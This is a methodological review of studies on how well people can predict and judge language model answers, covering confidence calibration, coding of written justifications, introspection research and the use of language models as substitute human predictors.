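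The quiz provides clear examples of overconfidence but a poor estimate of how common it was. The players chose to take part, and their answers had no consequences. Carlini also asks readers to send in questions that show "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", which suggests that the quiz favoured cases where ordinary expectations fail. Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently, so the results are best treated as a record of what some people expected of GPT-4 from 2023 onwards.

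### Confidence with and without explanations

When Hong and Roth's volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, to 63.4%. This suggests that much of the added confidence was unwarranted.

A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If each step on the rating scale stands for the same increase in probability, the volunteers were calibrated on average in both rounds only if "not confident at all" meant a 58% chance of being right and "very confident" meant a 64% chance. Few people would use the words that way, and the instructions told volunteers to choose the lowest rating when they were guessing at random, which would give them a 50% chance of being right.

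But the ratings can't establish miscalibration, because a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability. If 1 means 50% and 5 means 100%, the average rating in the second round corresponds to 92%, and the volunteers were overconfident by 29 points. If 1 still means 50% but 5 means 80%, the average corresponds to 75%, and they were overconfident by 12 points. Hong and Roth did not ask the volunteers what probabilities they meant by their ratings, and these may have differed from person to person.

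The wording of the question adds to the doubt. Under the written guidelines, volunteers were to rate their confidence that they could "reason about" the robot's answer, but the question on screen was about their confidence in predicting it. An explanation gives people something to reason about even if it doesn't settle the answer, so volunteers following the guidelines could sensibly give a higher rating without expecting to be right more often. They were also supposed to give a low rating if they could not say how they had reached their guess, but in the second round they could nearly always quote the explanation as their reason.

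Volunteers also gave their rating before they guessed, so it may not reflect their confidence in the guess itself. They had seen every question in the first round, so some of the increase may have come from familiarity.

Hong and Roth do not report a comparison of confidence on right and wrong predictions, and the overall averages don't show whether volunteers were more confident when they were right. The second-round average of 4.38 could arise if volunteers gave every right prediction a 5 and the wrong ones an average of 3.3, in which case their confidence would separate right from wrong predictions very well. It could also arise if they gave every wrong prediction a 5 and the right ones an average of 4.0, in which case predictions made with high confidence would be more likely to be wrong. AUC would distinguish these cases, and it works on a five-point scale because it uses only the order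 of the ratings.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares confidence with accuracy, although its participants were making scientific judgements, not predicting a model. Experts' confidence averaged 3.58 out of 5 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. For junior participants, the averages were 3.58 and 3.40. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.06 for experts and 0.10 for juniors, and only the juniors' was statistically significant. The ratings would therefore have been of little use for identifying correct judgements. This cannot be seen from the overall confidence averages, which were about 3.5.

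### Judging answers already on the screen

The evidence about calibration is better when people judge an answer the model has already given. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Participants did not have to predict what the model would say, so the results concern trust in a visible answer and may not carry over to simulatability.

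GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, a Google model from 2023, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that Vafa and colleagues also used. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered short trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers from one model. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned internally to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

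The table gives the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap, which is the same difference for AUC. "Matched wording" refers to explanations whose expressed certainty follows the model's internal confidence.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
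| ECE | People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC | People, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC | People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, people mostly overestimated how likely the multiple-choice answers were to be correct. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. People's estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities did so fairly well.

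The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of the selected ones. Anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it by 22 points. But the selection can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose answers produced the largest calibration error, because PaLM2 was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions.

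The AUC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. Under that formula, the participant with ten predictions would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. People tend to give round numbers and so produce many ties, while a model's internal probabilities seldom tie. If the researchers used this formula, they made people's discrimination look worse than it was. But the paper also gives 0.5 as the value for chance, so they may well have used standard software, which counts each tie as half.

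#### Wording and length

In another experiment, the models wrote explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty, beginning for example "I am not sure the answer is [B]". The explanations were long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of certainty. Participants' confidence closely followed the certainty expressed in the explanations for all three models.

Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also made people more confident than short ones did (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement did. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times more likely if length had no effect on this ability than if it had one. Both values are low partly because the wording in this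 experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence, so it misled people as often as it helped them.

Some of the explanations differed in content as well as tone. When asked why it was unsure of a correct answer about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 gave a mistaken reason and ended by recommending another option. Someone reading that explanation has good reason to doubt the first answer, whether or not the explanation begins with "I am not sure".

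#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule was to express low certainty when the model's probability was 0.65 or less, medium certainty up to 0.75, and high certainty above that. The researchers applied this rule to existing ratings and kept only those where the wording fit, so no participant saw a full set of explanations chosen this way. Calibration error fell for all three models, and discrimination improved. A further experiment, with 81 people and different prompts for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, gave similar results.

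The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, so the table probably overstates the benefit. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUC averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried. These averages still amount to a little over half of the improvement in the table, even though they include badly chosen cut-offs. People who regularly used a model with matched wording might learn to take the wording more seriously than these participants did, since most of the wording the participants saw was uninformative.

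Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own answer, and their answers were no more accurate on the questions with matched wording. People could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

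The method also depends on the model's confidence being informative, and two 2026 studies show how this can fail. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had. The higher confidence in the model's own answers fits Steyvers and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a model, once it commits to an answer, tends to produce text that supports it.

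*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on working out an author's age. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence close to 88% almost every time, so wording based on that number would hardly vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 stated higher confidence when it was right, but the correlation was only 0.12. The task is unusual, and the study used the models' stated confidence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities. Still, matching the wording of answers to stated confidence like this would make people more confident without making them better informed, and for three of the models it would lead people to trust wrong answers more than right ones.

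### Felt understanding and tested understanding

People can rate how well they understand a model as a whole, rather than rate single predictions. Psychologists have found that people usually overrate their understanding of complex things, such as bicycles, until they have to explain them, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people using explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment.

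The model used seven facts about each borrower to predict risk. A table of 16 loan requests showed its predictions, with coloured shading for how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants explored the table, wrote an account of how the model worked, and answered eight prediction questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's predicted risk would fall into, and two asked which of three requests the model would rate highest or lowest. Participants then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online alone.

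| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing about the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and online participants got 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from random guessing. People had therefore learned something about the model, but far less than many of them seem to have thought. After seeing their results, 67% of the online group and 45% of the supervised group lowered their rating of how well they understood the model. The online group ended up feeling they understood it less well than before they saw any explanations.

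Answering the prediction questions did not lower the ratings in either group. Apparently, people can't tell how badly they are doing just from predicting a model's behaviour, and have to see what the model did. By design, Hong and Roth's volunteers and the participants in the Steyvers study rated their confidence without this feedback. Writing about the model did lower the ratings of the supervised group, who spent longer on the task (an average of 11 minutes, compared with 7 for the online group).

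The online participants were also more confident in their individual predictions, although they missed the range containing the model's prediction by an average of 1.22 steps, compared with 1.07 for the supervised group. The groups differed in how the researchers recruited them and in how long they explored the explanations, so the comparison can't show why the less accurate group was more confident.

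Chromik and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the model's output before seeing explanations. The online group's ratings rose by 0.42 points when the explanations appeared, but their accuracy may have risen too. The seven-point scale also has no fixed relation to a test score. A rating of 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others, and someone could understand that and still miss the exact risk range. Asking people how many of the eight questions they expected to get right would have allowed a direct comparison with their scores.

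Researchers still use ratings of understanding to evaluate explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) reported that explanations written by a language model moderately raised people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions and their trust in the AI. Chromik's results suggest that such a rise may not mean people can predict the model better. Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict their accuracy.

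How well people feel they understand something sometimes matches how well they do when tested. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the kinds of explanation that people found easy were also the ones whose content they understood best. That test covered what the explanations said, and people can judge their own understanding of that more easily than their understanding of how a model will behave in a new case. By contrast, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their tested understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it.

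## What written justifications show

Written justifications can show how a participant reached a prediction, which a right-or-wrong score can't. Suppose three people correctly predict that a model will say some birds can fly. One writes "Some birds obviously can", which is an opinion about birds. Another writes "It said most birds fly, so it has to accept 'some'", which is an inference about the model. The third writes "No idea, I just picked yes". All three get the same score, but only the second person's justification gives any sign that they understand the model.

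In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) describe a case in which students made winning choices based on mistaken beliefs about AI models. In 2024, they had 72 students play a number game against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick zero. More students chose zero against the models than against other people. Those who chose it against the models explained their choice by the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, by their tendency to cooperate. Both models actually picked 50, so zero won, as would any other number below 50. The students' explanations revealed two mistaken beliefs that their choices alone could not have shown.

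Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They also described how they thought the algorithm worked. Two researchers rated every description from 0 (no match with the real algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

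Only 133 people gave a description that matched the algorithm strongly or completely. About 100 others (8% of participants) scored at least 80% on the predictions but gave descriptions that matched it weakly or not at all. So even if all 133 good descriptions came from high scorers, about two in five high scorers misdescribed the algorithm.

One participant scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words on top, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others were almost perfect because they gave lower ranks to posts from 15 to 17 days earlier, while the algorithm was counting first-person pronouns. These rules worked because of accidental patterns in the posts and would probably fail on a different set. People who made the less serious mistake of thinking that the "most likes" algorithm ranked posts by replies could do just as well, because the two orders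 agreed on every pair the researchers compared.

### Four patterns in one study

Hong and Roth describe four patterns in their volunteers' justifications.

In one type of case, the explanation gives a reason that also answers the follow-up question. One volunteer noted that GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme offering free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and concluded that few US students are guaranteed lunch at school. In another, the follow-up question is nearly the same as the starter question, so volunteers expect the same answer. They often predict correctly before seeing an explanation, so the explanation adds little. One volunteer wrote that the explanation supported the answer by mentioning that the National Zoo in Washington has no harbour seals.

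In the third pattern, the follow-up question changes a condition that the explanation doesn't discuss. One explanation depended on "if all conditions align", and the volunteer was not sure whether the model would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. In the fourth pattern, a convincing but irrelevant detail misleads the volunteer, who may abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

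The lunch and police examples involve the same kind of reasoning. Both volunteers applied a statement from the explanation to the follow-up question, and the inference from "eligible students" to "few students" is no stronger than the one from "more dangerous jobs" to police officers. Hong and Roth can call one a useful criterion and the other a distraction because they know what GPT-4 answered. The volunteers did not know its answers, so the two patterns may be a single strategy that sometimes works.

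The study must have produced at least 700 justifications, since it asked 50 follow-up questions of each of seven types in each of two phases. Hong and Roth quote four and do not report how many fit each pattern. They chose the cases "to reflect the main quantitative patterns", so the cases illustrate the accuracy results but can't independently confirm them. In their abstract, they go too far by presenting this analysis as evidence that explanations help people predict more accurately.

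Counts would be especially useful for the fourth pattern. Explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points overall, which could mean that they changed very few predictions, or that they corrected many and made almost as many others wrong.

### What the instructions suggested

Hong and Roth gave the volunteers written guidelines that described several of these patterns before they made any predictions. Besides the rules about same and opposite conditions mentioned earlier, the guidelines encouraged volunteers to quote the explanation in the second phase, and included a sample justification that applied a quoted statement to the follow-up question. Volunteers who wrote this way may have reasoned this way, or may just have followed the instructions.

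The guidelines also discouraged some honest justifications by including "I think the correct answer is yes" and "Just a guess" among their examples of less useful ones. Someone who predicted GPT-4's answer by working out the truth therefore had a reason to write "the robot will think" instead of "I think". Hong and Roth had good reason to remind people to predict the robot's answer, and they did ask volunteers to admit when they could not tell. Even so, the justifications probably make working out the truth and guessing at random look rarer than they were.

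The explanations people see also affect the reasons they give. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in a picture. Before each prediction, they listed features they thought influenced the classifier. Some participants saw example images with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the output. Features the maps could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those listed by people who did not. Accuracy was 60.7% with maps and 55.1% without. The maps changed what people wrote far more than they improved predictions, so citing features from an explanation is weak evidence that someone understands the model better.

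In the same study, participants predicted that the classifier would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the test images. Their written reasons, which cited features such as ears, legs and backgrounds, would not have revealed this general optimism, so researchers need to examine the predictions as well.

### Coding the reasons

A sounder analysis starts with a neutral question, such as "How did you arrive at this prediction?", and gives no sample answers. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains why the wording matters. A participant who is asked "Did you use X?" can say "yes" without remembering anything, so an unprompted mention of X is stronger evidence. Researchers should also test the question beforehand. In the saliency-map study, many people misunderstood a question about which features the classifier ignored, and the researchers had to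 leave those answers out of the analysis.

The next step is a codebook that defines the categories and gives examples. The one below covers five likely strategies, with invented justifications for predictions about whether GPT-4 will say pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca.

| Strategy | Basis for the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-guessing | The participant's own view of the right answer | "Pork is hard to buy in Morocco." |
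| Answer-repeating | The model's answer to the starter question | "It said yes about the BLT, so it will say yes again." |
| Criterion matching | A reason given in the model's explanation | "It says people there seldom eat pork, and pork belly is pork." |
| Beliefs about AI | How the participant thinks AI models behave in general | "Chatbots usually agree with whatever you ask." |
| Pure guess | None | "I just picked one." |

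All five justifications could accompany the same wrong guess of "yes". Real justifications will be harder to classify, so the codebook also needs an "other" category and a rule for texts that mention two strategies. Researchers can develop the codebook on a small sample of justifications and then apply it unchanged to the rest.

Two people should code the texts independently, without knowing whether each prediction was right. Coders who know the outcome may describe the same reasoning as criterion matching when the prediction was right and as a distraction when it was wrong. They should also not know whether the participant had seen an explanation, although this is harder to hide because many texts will quote the explanation. If the texts from both phases are mixed and their labels removed, the coders will at least not always know which phase a text came from.

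#### Measuring agreement

Two coders will agree on some texts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the share of texts on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders read 100 justifications and mark those that show answer-repeating. Both mark 35, neither marks 45, only the first marks 5, and only the second marks 15. They agree on 80 justifications, so *pₒ* = 0.80. The first coder marks 40% of the justifications and the second marks 50%, so chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

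The same 80% agreement can mean much less for a rare strategy. Suppose both coders mark 2 texts as truth-guessing, neither marks 78, the first alone marks 8, and the second alone marks 12. Chance agreement is now 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.788, and kappa is only 0.06. The coders agree on only 2 of the 22 texts that at least one of them marks as truth-guessing, and the rest of their agreement comes from the 78 texts that neither marks.

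Percentages of agreement between coders are difficult to interpret alone. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) collected written answers from 69 people who watched an AI agent play a version of noughts and crosses on a larger board. The researchers sorted the answers with 35 codes, some of which covered the reasons behind predictions. Pairs of coders agreed 80% to 82% of the time on samples of at least a fifth of the data, which could be good or poor agreement depending on how common each code was. Popowski and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.85 for their ratings of all the descriptions, which is clearly high. The weighting gives partial credit when two coders choose neighbouring points on the scale.

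The game study's scoring method also let participants gain points just by repeating a correct idea. The researchers gave each idea a weight, such as 15 points for noticing that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and −15 for thinking that it was learning, and multiplied the weight by the number of times a participant expressed the idea. People with a redesigned interface averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for those with the original one. The saliency-map researchers avoided rewarding repetition by dividing the number of mentions of each kind by the participant's total.

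### Accuracy and confidence by strategy

Once the texts are coded, researchers can compare how accurate and how confident people were with each strategy. In a study by Popowski and colleagues, participants whose descriptions completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of its rankings correctly, so people who had found the right rule seldom had trouble applying it. Those with a strong match scored 90%, and those with no match scored 55%, a little better than random guessing.

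Many participants relied on familiar ideas about social media. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, such as likes and replies, 44% said it used engagement. Smaller shares wrongly named the time of posting (19%), political leaning (17%) and controversy (6%). More than 50 participants said they had added features after practice questions contradicted their first idea. One began with the time of posting, added engagement, then wondered about political content. These participants seldom specified how the features combined, so almost any ranking could seem to fit their descriptions.

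But the large differences in accuracy don't measure how much having the right description helps, because some algorithms were easier to predict than others. Of the 133 good descriptions, 125 came from people who had one of five algorithms built around a single familiar idea, such as the number of likes or how toxic a post was. Participants predicted those five correctly 85% of the time and the other twenty 54% of the time. It would be fairer to compare people who had the same algorithm but described it differently.

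Studies of language models also need to compare strategies within each question type, to reduce the effect of question difficulty. People will probably use answer-repeating most often when the follow-up question closely resembles the starter question, and criterion matching more often when it doesn't. Answer-repeating could then look like the better strategy because people used it on easier questions.

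Comparing confidence across strategies could also help explain why Hong and Roth's volunteers became so much more confident in the second phase. If volunteers were most confident but not most accurate when they quoted the explanation, the explanations probably gave them something to say without helping them much to predict the model's next answer.

Coders can partly check a justification by seeing whether it matches the prediction. For example, someone who writes that the model will repeat its answer should have predicted the same answer as before. People's reasons usually do match their choices. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1966 card-sorting experiment in which participants' stated reasons matched their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, a reason invented after a choice will also match it, so a match does not show that the reason led to the choice.

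### Whether people know how they decided

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In their view, people who explain a decision may be working out what would plausibly have caused it rather than remembering how they made it. Their reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

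In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Another study they describe is closer to a test of simulatability. Sixty students estimated how people would behave on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned what one randomly chosen person had done. That example strongly affected the estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. A volunteer who sees one GPT-4 answer before predicting another may also be unable to tell how much the first answer influenced the prediction.

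Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job applicant's file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and reported how far details such as good grades or a spilled cup of coffee had affected each rating. The outsiders, who had not read the file, said how such details would affect their own ratings. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

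Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers could apply this standard to prediction studies by showing a second group the questions and the participants' predictions and asking them to write the participants' probable reasons. If coders find the same strategies in both sets of texts, the participants' justifications may contain little more than common sense about how someone would answer.

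These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but add that no programme of experiments was continuing their work.

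Ericsson and Simon replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report information while they are paying attention to it and for a short time afterwards, because it is still in short-term memory. They can't report steps that have become automatic or information they never attended to. If asked about those, they have to infer an answer.

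On this view, many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected were predictable. Some participants had to explain why they had acted differently from people in another group, or say how they would have reacted to a different version of the experiment, which nobody could have done from memory. A shopper might remember noticing the texture of the last pair of stockings, but could not remember which pair they would have chosen if the order had been different.

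The two articles disagree less than their reputations suggest. Both accept that people often answer questions about causes with theories, and they differ mainly in how much they expect people to remember about their own thinking. Hong and Roth's volunteers wrote their justifications straight after guessing, so Ericsson and Simon's model suggests that a volunteer could accurately report noticing a phrase in the explanation. Nisbett and Wilson would add that the phrase may not have determined the guess. Volunteers were also asked in the guidelines to explain why they thought the robot would answer "yes" or "no", which is more likely to produce an argument for the guess than a memory of making it.

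Participants who write their reasons before predicting can't be defending an answer they have already given, although they may have one in mind. The reason may also help them reach a prediction, which would make it part of how they decided. Whether participants write before or after predicting, researchers can test a stated reason by changing the material. If many participants cite one sentence of an explanation, researchers can show another group the explanation without it. If the predictions stay the same, the sentence probably mattered less than participants thought.

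### Whether writing changes the prediction

Having to give a reason can change how people think. Ericsson and Simon review several experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs. In a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, people who had to state a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. In a 1971 follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently showed a similar reduction in moves, so the benefit seems to come from finding a reason rather than saying it aloud.

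Thinking aloud affects people's decisions less than defending them does, because people only report thoughts they already have. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart solved about as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Researchers who want to disturb predictions as little as possible could therefore ask participants to say what they are thinking as they decide, but not to defend it. Speaking may also produce franker answers than writing. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of creativity in which people who wrote down their ideas censored them more than people who spoke.

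The puzzle results may not carry over to predictions about a model. Planning helps with the Tower of Hanoi because the solver can see all the necessary information. Someone predicting GPT-4's answer may lack the information they need, however carefully they reason. Writing a justification could even make them less accurate. A volunteer might have a hunch that GPT-4 will say pork belly is easy to find in Casablanca, but be unable to say why. The opposite prediction is easy to justify from the explanation, so the volunteer might choose that and be wrong.

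Asking for the justification after the guess reduces this risk but does not remove it. After the first trial, participants know they will have to justify every prediction, so they may start choosing answers that are easy to justify. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign participants to write no justification, write one before guessing, or write one afterwards. If a study is too small for three groups, researchers could ask for justifications on a few random trials, making each request only after the guess, so that participants don't have to justify most of their predictions.

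## Language models as substitutes for human predictors

Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment collected 2,166 predictions from students, while the five language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* made about 406,000 predictions without explanations and as many again with them. Chen and colleagues had already used LLM simulators in 2023 because of the cost of human judgements. Testing a single explanation takes several follow-up questions, and three people had to read each one. Some research would be impossible without automation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model by rewarding reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers, and the simulator may have to score 16,000 pieces of reasoning in each round.

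The standard a simulator must meet depends on how researchers use it. To estimate people's accuracy, it must be right about as often as they are. To estimate how much explanations help people, it must gain about as much accuracy from the explanations as people do. Comparing two explanations requires less, because the simulator only has to rank them as people would.

Researchers usually check how often a simulator and a person make the same prediction, but a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the simulator is suitable for any of these uses. Suppose the two agree on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, both before and after seeing explanations, and the person's score rises from 60 to 62. On each of the ten questions where they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, so the simulator's score can be up to ten points above or below the person's. The simulator therefore scores between 50 and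 70 before the explanations and between 52 and 72 after them, so its score could change by anything from −18 to +22 points.

### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 their crowdworkers' task of judging what answer, if any, an explanation implied. On the StrategyQA questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.486 and 0.504, respectively). The older GPT-3 agreed with people less (0.339). On the second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4's agreement with people (0.296) was again similar to the agreement between people (0.265), but both were low.

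These figures support only a narrow use of simulators. Every predictor, human or GPT-4, saw the explanation and had to work out what it implied, which is closer to reading comprehension than to unaided prediction. None made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations help GPT-4 as much as they help people.

In their first 2026 study, Hong and Roth compared two LLM judges with their volunteers and found less agreement. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, made the same prediction as the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, agreement averaged about 57% across question types, both without and with explanations. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If judge and volunteers each answered "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of questions by chance, and 60% agreement would mean a kappa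 of only 0.2.

The judges could have predicted GPT-4 well despite their low agreement with the volunteers. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations, so a judge that predicted every answer correctly would have agreed with them 61.4% of the time. The weaker judge's agreement with the volunteers was within about ten points of their accuracy on every type of question. Agreement was lowest on flipped presuppositions, at 35% without explanations and 30% with explanations, and people most often got those questions wrong. This pattern fits a judge that was usually right about GPT-4, which would make it a poor substitute for people because it wouldn't make their mistakes.

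The stronger judge's figures are harder to explain. On questions with added context, volunteers who saw explanations were right 82% of the time, and the judge was right on 82% or 83% of the full set. If both were that accurate on the same yes/no questions, they would agree on at least 64% of them, but the reported agreement is 48%. Either the user study's questions were very unusual or the comparison contains an error.

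### Declining to guess

Explanations appeared to help Hong and Roth's judges far more than their volunteers. On average, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge, about 15 for the stronger judge and two for the volunteers. But unlike the volunteers, who had to answer "yes" or "no" every time, the judges could decline to guess. Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction, so a judge could raise its score just by answering more often.

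The table shows one condition, in which the weaker judge saw GPT-4's chain-of-thought and predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5. The last row is the judge's calculated score if it had guessed at random whenever it declined to predict.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 44.2% | 77.2% | +33.0 |
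| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80.8% | 85.4% | +4.6 |
| Accuracy, declining counted as wrong | 35.8% | 65.9% | +30.1 |
| Accuracy, random guesses added | 63.7% | 77.3% | +13.6 |

Most of the 30-point gain came from attempting more questions. If the judge had attempted 77.2% of them with no improvement in accuracy, it would have scored 62.4%. If it had guessed randomly on the questions it declined, the gain would have been about 14 points, still much better than the volunteers' two-point loss on this type of question. The real gain could be even smaller, because the judge might have beaten chance on the questions it declined, and it declined more of them before seeing explanations. To find out, Hong and Roth would have had to force the judge to answer.

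The questions with added context come close to a forced test, because the stronger judge attempted 96% of them even without an explanation. On these questions, GPT-4's chain-of-thought raised the judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 83.2%, while the volunteers' accuracy rose six points. Such figures need some caution because a few entries in Hong and Roth's appendix can't be right, including an accuracy of 35.8% where the judge attempted only 33.2% of the questions.

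Hong and Roth also measured how often the judges repeated the starter answer. When given explanations of GPT-4's answers, the stronger judge did so less often on every type of question, by 2 to 10 points. The weaker judge's rate fell by 20 points or more on questions with flipped presuppositions but hardly changed on questions with added context. When GPT-4's starter answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, both judges repeated the answer 20 to 30 points less often.

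This last result, which Hong and Roth treat as a correction, may not be an improvement, because the judge's task is to predict GPT-4, and GPT-4 may repeat a mistake it has made before. A judge that notices the mistake and switches to the true answer is truth-guessing, which improves its predictions only if GPT-4 also dropped the mistake. Hong and Roth do not report how often it did. The effect also did not appear everywhere. With Llama 3.3's post-hoc explanations, the stronger judge repeated wrong starter answers slightly more often on five of the seven question types.

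### Solving the task instead of using the explanation

ConSim, an automated test from 2025, resembles the forward simulation test that Hase and Bansal gave to students. A language model, called the simulator, reads a description of a classification task, some texts with the classifier's outputs, and explanations of how the classifier works. It then predicts the outputs for new texts, half of which the classifier got wrong. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues, two of whom had helped create ConSim, repeated the test with more datasets, more kinds of explanation and four simulators. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three simulators but worsened those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

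Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves and make little use of the explanations. Simulators could score above 70% on some datasets when they were given only the names of the categories, and their predictions changed little from prompt to prompt. On a set of film reviews, they gave the correct label almost every time with every prompt. When a set is balanced between the classifier's right and wrong answers, the correct label matches the classifier's output only about half the time.

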